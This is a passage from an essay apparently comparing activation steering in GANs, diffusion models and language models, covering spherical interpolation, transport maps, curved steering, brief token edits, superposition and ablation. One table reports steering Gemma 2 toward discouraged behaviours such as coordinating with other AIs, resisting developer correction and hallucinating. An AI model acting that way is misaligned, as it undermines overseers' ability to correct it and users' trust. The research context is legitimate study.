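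Aparin and Gaintseva tested the reasoning behind these methods on seven models with 1 to 70 billion weights, using truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity as concepts. They trained linear classifiers on the activations, on the same activations scaled to length 1, and on the lengths alone. The classifiers trained on the original and scaled activations were about equally accurate, while those trained on lengths did little better than chance. For these concepts, then, almost all the information the classifiers could use is in the direction of the activations.

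However, keeping the original length was not always best. At γ = 0.7, making the rotated activation 1.2 times as long as the original improved perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and hardly changed the strength of the concept. Greater lengths could improve perplexity further, since 1.2 was the highest value tested.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that in a vector of fixed length, a strong concept leaves too little room for other information. If x starts out perpendicular to s, rotating it to γ = 0.7 shrinks its other components to 71% of their original size, and the extra length brings them back to 86%. Rescaling an edited GAN code to its usual length weakens its other features in the same way. The next layer normalises its input, so the extra length doesn't affect what it computes, but later layers add their outputs to a longer vector and so change its direction less. This may partly explain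 the effect of the extra length.

### Estimating the distribution from examples

A different response to the missing distribution is to measure it. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, recorded activations for two sets of inputs, such as toxic and non-toxic sentences. For each number in the activation, they sorted the values in both sets, paired the smallest with the smallest and so on, and fitted a straight line

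T(a) = ωa + β

to the pairs. With ω = 1 this is the ordinary mean difference. Other values of ω also adjust the spread.

Suppose an activation has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in the first set, and mean 5 and standard deviation 0.5 in the second. A value of 4 is two standard deviations above the first mean. Adding the mean difference gives 7, which is four standard deviations above the second mean. The fitted line T gives 5 + 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 6, which is still two standard deviations above the mean. The edit replaces a with (1 − λ)a + λT(a), so the strength λ has a natural scale, with λ = 1 moving the activation completely from one distribution to the other.

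| | Gemma 2, 2B | Llama 3, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| **Toxic continuations** | | |
| No steering | 4.17% | 5.80% |
| Mean difference | 0.54% | 1.38% |
| Fitted line | 0.56% | 1.35% |
| **Correct answers on TruthfulQA** | | |
| No steering | 21.1% | 25.5% |
| Mean difference | 25.1% | 32.9% |
| Fitted line | 26.0% | 33.2% |

In both tests, adjusting the spread made little difference. The fitted line's advantage is that a user can start at a strength (λ) of 1 instead of searching for the right value. When Rodríguez and colleagues steered Gemma toward seven topics, such as football and clouds, the fitted line worked best at λ ≈ 1, where the median share of sentences about the topic was 87%. The mean difference worked best at about 2.5, and a version of inference-time intervention needed about 5 for a similar result.

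### Following a curve

A sphere is only a rough guide to where activations normally lie. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a language model whose activations represent a bell-shaped distribution of numbers. When the mean changes and the standard deviation stays at 100, the activations move along a curve. Steering in a straight line from a mean of 300 toward a mean of 700 takes the activations off the curve, and when the predicted mean reaches 500, the predictions are much too spread out. Steering along the curve changes the mean and keeps the standard deviation close to 100.

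White had a similar problem when interpolating between two codes, since the ends of the path were normal but the midpoint was not. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes different steering methods as shortest paths under different measures of distance. If every region of activation space counts equally, the shortest path is a straight line. If distances depend on where activations naturally occur, the path follows the data. White's solution, spherical interpolation, is the special case in which the data lie on a sphere. White knew this shape in advance from the distribution of z, but for a language model it has to be inferred from examples.

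How much the curvature matters depends on the concept. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song et al., 2026) compared distances measured along the data with straight-line distances and found large differences for some concepts. Its curved method beat steering with ordinary principal components, especially for those concepts. That is a fairly weak baseline, and a later test in *Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham et al., 2026) also included the mean difference.

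The steering method KAS computes a separate direction for each activation. Examples of the desired behaviour pull the activation toward them and examples of the unwanted behaviour push it away, with nearby examples getting more weight. Suppose all the unwanted activations are at 0, while half the desired ones are at −3 and half are at 3. Both groups have mean zero, so steering by the difference in means would not move any activation, whereas KAS would move an activation at 1 toward 3.

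The table shows how likely the nine-billion-weight version of Gemma 2 was to choose the answer that matched a behaviour its instructions discouraged. Corrigibility means accepting correction from the developers.

| Behaviour | No steering | Mean difference | Curveball | KAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 8.7% | 39.5% | 27.5% | 40.2% |
| Corrigibility | 0.1% | 33.8% | 35.1% | 43.5% |
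| Hallucination | 24.0% | 44.0% | 26.0% | 55.0% |
| Preferring immediate reward | 1.3% | 49.6% | 51.4% | 58.5% |

KAS did best on all four, but the plain mean difference beat Curveball on two of them. No method had much effect on two other behaviours, sycophancy and survival instinct. The extra flexibility of curved methods therefore helps in some cases but not all. Each behaviour had only 50 test questions.

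### The model reads its own steered text

GAN methods edit the representation once per image, while most methods for steering language models apply the vector again for every token. A steering edit can affect later text through both the stored keys and values and the words the model has already written.

An edit's effect can persist after the edit stops, solely through the words the model has already written. Suppose an edit raises the probability of opening with "Sorry" from 1% to 90%, and the unedited model continues with a refusal 95% of the time after that word. Applying the edit only while the model generates the first token then produces a refusal in at least 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% of answers.

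Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, tested such brief edits on four Qwen and OLMo models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights. They steered only one to five tokens, starting with the last token of the prompt, and compared this with steering every token. The brief edits often kept much of the effect on safety, sentiment and politeness, and they lowered accuracy on other tasks less. Steering every token still had a stronger effect in some cases. On math problems, a brief edit could also determine how the model formatted its final answer, even though the model wrote out its reasoning between the edit and the answer.

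A short edit usually needs to be stronger. Zhu and Zhu derived an approximate exchange rate for a single attention head. If positions with attention weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 all receive a vector at strength 1, adding it only at the second position requires a strength of

(0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1) / 0.2 = 2

The calculation assumes the attention weights stay the same. It matches one head's output at one moment, so it doesn't predict the best strength for steering a whole answer.

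Zhu and Zhu leave open whether the effect persists through the altered activations or through the text. *VERS* (2026), which steers reasoning models at breaks in their answers, tests this more directly. It runs each steered answer through the model twice with identical words, once with the edits and once without. The edits strongly changed the probability of the tokens immediately after a steered break, about 1% of all tokens, but hardly changed the rest. Any lasting effect in this case must therefore have come mainly through the words rather than the altered activations. The result may not apply to formatting, where the effect appears long after the edit.

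Applying an edit repeatedly could also let errors build up. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) argues that ordinary steering can grow stronger across layers and tokens, and avoids this by changing the stored keys and values once, after the model has read the prompt. But in *VERS*, the effect neither faded over long answers nor made them more repetitive. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists the largest strengths used in its experiments:

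| Tokens steered | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

The limit is the same for steering all output tokens as for steering the last prompt token, which suggests that repetition during writing is not the main danger. Steering the whole prompt lowers the limit sharply, perhaps because it distorts what the model has been asked.

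### One subject or every subject

In a generator trained only on portraits, every latent code produces a face, so a smile direction always has a face to act on. A language model has to handle recipes, legal questions and computer code, and it isn't clear how a cheerfulness vector should change a sorting algorithm. This variety also makes it more likely that a concept occupies several separate regions of activation space, as in the example where the mean difference was zero.

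This difference is one of degree, and it affects GANs too. For example, Schwettmann and colleagues' BigGAN directions worked much less well in a new kind of scene. Some of the best results for curved steering also come from narrow tasks. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) reached the intended answer on all four tasks of an arithmetic benchmark, and its paths produced more natural intermediate behaviour than other methods when there were few possible answers. Earlier curved methods needed labelled groups in a known order or cycle, which few concepts in ordinary writing have.

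Steering can work on general text, as Rodríguez and colleagues' topic vectors did, but the broad range of subjects makes a vector's effects harder to check. A GAN user could get a fair idea of what a direction did by inspecting a few dozen faces, whereas a few dozen hotel reviews would show little about how a vector affects legal advice.

### Words change in jumps

As the strength of a GAN edit increases, a mouth can widen by a few pixels at a time, so the user can see what the direction does and stop at the right point. A language model's probabilities also change gradually, but its text changes in jumps. Suppose the model gives "old" a score of 2.0 and "amazing" a score of 1.5, and each unit of steering raises the second score by 0.1. If the model always picks the word with the highest score, the text stays the same until the strength passes 5. Then "amazing" replaces "old", and everything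 after it may change too.

Rodríguez and colleagues steered a language model's story beginning "Once upon a time" toward football. Without steering, the story was about an old man who gathered mushrooms in a forest. At half strength, it was about a woman called Sarah who played soccer on Saturdays, and at full strength it described how people used to watch football on television. The amount of football increased, but the story also changed each time. By contrast, when they steered an image model toward a cyberpunk style, it drew the same cat on the same laptop with more and more neon.

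Measuring word probabilities or averaging over many texts can reveal the gradual change. With GANs, one face at each strength was often informative, but generating only one text at each strength gives poor evidence about a steering vector.

### Single units

The method in *GAN Dissection* relied on positions in the picture, and token positions are a poor substitute for them. For example, no position in the prompt corresponds to the third paragraph of an answer the model has not yet written.

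The method also needed a fairly small set of units for each object. Many researchers think that language models store concepts in superposition, with more features than units. Three features can share two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only f₂ is present, the dot products with the three directions are −0.5, 1 and −0.5. A later layer that sets negative values to zero can then detect f₂. This works as long as few features occur together. If all three are present, their directions add up to zero and the layer can detect none of them.

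Switching off the first unit removes f₁ completely, but it also lowers the reading for f₂ or f₃ from 1 to 0.75. If a feature's direction in a large model is spread evenly over 4,096 numbers, setting one of them to zero removes only about 0.02% of its squared length. The edit slightly weakens thousands of features and removes none. Ablating the feature's whole direction removes the feature and barely affects others whose directions are nearly perpendicular to it, so directions are a better choice than units.

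*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes "massive activations", a few numbers in the residual stream that appear in early layers and dominate the stream until a later layer cancels them. They hardly depend on the input, yet setting even the largest few to zero makes a model collapse, according to *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026). Ranking units by the damage their removal causes would therefore put these first, even though the collapse doesn't show that they represent the concept under study.

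#### When later layers compensate

An ablation can also appear harmless because the rest of the network makes up for it. McGrath and colleagues found in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another could compensate. Suppose an early layer adds 2 to the score for "Paris", and a later one adds whatever is needed to reach 3. Normally the later layer adds 1. With the early layer switched off, it adds 3, and the score is unchanged. The early layer therefore appears to do nothing, although it normally supplies two thirds of the score.

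Later layers can also remove what an earlier layer has written. The *Primer* describes a small transformer in which several attention heads erase information written by a head in the first layer. If later layers erase a steering vector in the same way, adding it early may have less effect than we would expect from its length.

GANs have a related limitation: activating door units in the sky does not produce a door there. But the residual stream probably makes compensation easier in transformers. When one layer's output is missing, later layers still receive the sum of the other earlier layers' outputs. In a plain GAN, each layer receives only the output of the one before it.

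### Diffusion models as a test

GANs and language models differ in both what they produce and how they work, so either difference could explain why a method fails to transfer. Image diffusion models help separate the two explanations because they produce the same kind of output with different kinds of network. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) uses a mainly convolutional network, while FLUX.1 uses a transformer.

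| | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Not a transformer | StyleGAN, SDXL | Radford's review network |
| Transformer | FLUX.1 | GPT-2, Llama, Gemma |

Kwon and colleagues had already found a place to edit convolutional diffusion models in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* (2022). The network shrinks the noisy picture to a small grid of features, then enlarges it. Changing the activations in that small grid altered attributes such as smiling, and the same change worked on different images. This space is a hidden layer, but people can use it much as they used StyleGAN's w.

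Rodríguez and colleagues applied their fitted lines to SDXL and FLUX.1. They took 2,048 image captions, added descriptions of a style such as watercolour or anime, and fitted the lines from the plain captions to the altered ones. They then steered images for 512 new captions. In SDXL, the share of images that a classifier assigned to the intended style rose from about 12% to about 95%, and the images kept about 80% of their measured similarity to the original caption. The best strength was λ = 1 in both networks, as it had been for language models. Inference-time intervention worked best at a strength of 2 in SDXL and 1 in FLUX.1.

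The method could also remove objects. Image models often draw a pink elephant when the prompt says there isn't one. As λ rose, the elephant gradually disappeared while the plate of food in the same picture remained. Inference-time intervention removed unwanted objects only at strengths that destroyed the rest of the image.

KAS also worked on FLUX.1. Abdullaev and colleagues tested it on 60 captions with the cyberpunk style. At most steering strengths, it produced the style more often than the mean difference did while still matching the captions well. The test covered only one style and did not compare KAS with the fitted lines, but the result suggests that letting the direction depend on the activation is useful for images as well as text.

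These results make it unlikely that the transformer architecture prevents steering along a direction. FLUX.1 is a transformer, and its images change as gradually as a GAN's, so the sudden jumps in steered text come from the medium of text. Running a model repeatedly doesn't cause the jumps by itself either, because diffusion models also run several times and use their own intermediate results as input. However, the diffusion models in these tests needed only four steps, while a language model may run thousands of times for one answer.

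The tests don't show whether units are equally easy to use in both kinds of network. Rodríguez and colleagues applied the same change at every position in the image, so they did not try to place an object in a particular spot.

### The case for a common structure

The same method, subtracting one average from another, works in word vectors, GANs, diffusion models and language models. One possible explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent many concepts as directions, so moving along a direction changes how strongly the concept is present. If this is right, the differences between GANs and transformers mainly affect the details of an edit.

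Ostermann and colleagues describe a formal version of the linear representation hypothesis by Park and colleagues (2024), who distinguish a direction that detects a concept from one that changes it. Park and colleagues show that the two correspond under a suitable definition of angles. Without such a definition they can differ, as they did for the normals of GAN classifiers. Park and colleagues found directions for many concepts in Llama 2. Ostermann and colleagues don't claim that every concept is linear, and they warn that some claims of linearity become empty if "linear" is defined loosely enough. They consider approximately linear structure in many places enough for steering.

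The best evidence for this side is that Rodríguez and colleagues' fitted lines worked at the same strength in language models, a convolutional image model and an image transformer. In language models, the gap between those lines and the plain mean difference was small, which suggests that a simple shift captures most of what matters for toxicity and truthfulness. Linear classifiers also work equally well after length is removed, which suggests the same thing.

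The curved path for the mean of a distribution is evidence against the linear hypothesis, and so is the strong distortion that Raval and colleagues measured for some concepts. *MetaSteer* (2026) likewise reports that steering has a more linear effect for some concepts than for others. But Jahanian and colleagues' curved paths for zooming suggest that GANs had curved structure too. Curvature is therefore weak evidence that transformers differ from GANs, although it limits the linear hypothesis in both.

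I think the structure that GANs and transformers share matters more for choosing a direction, and their differences matter more for choosing units, setting the strength and judging the output. I am least sure about the units, because no study described here has searched an image transformer for them as *GAN Dissection* searched a GAN. FLUX.1 would be a good place to try, since it has positions in the picture like a GAN and a residual stream like a language model. If 20 of its units controlled doors, superposition in transformers would be a weaker explanation for why single units are hard to use in language models.
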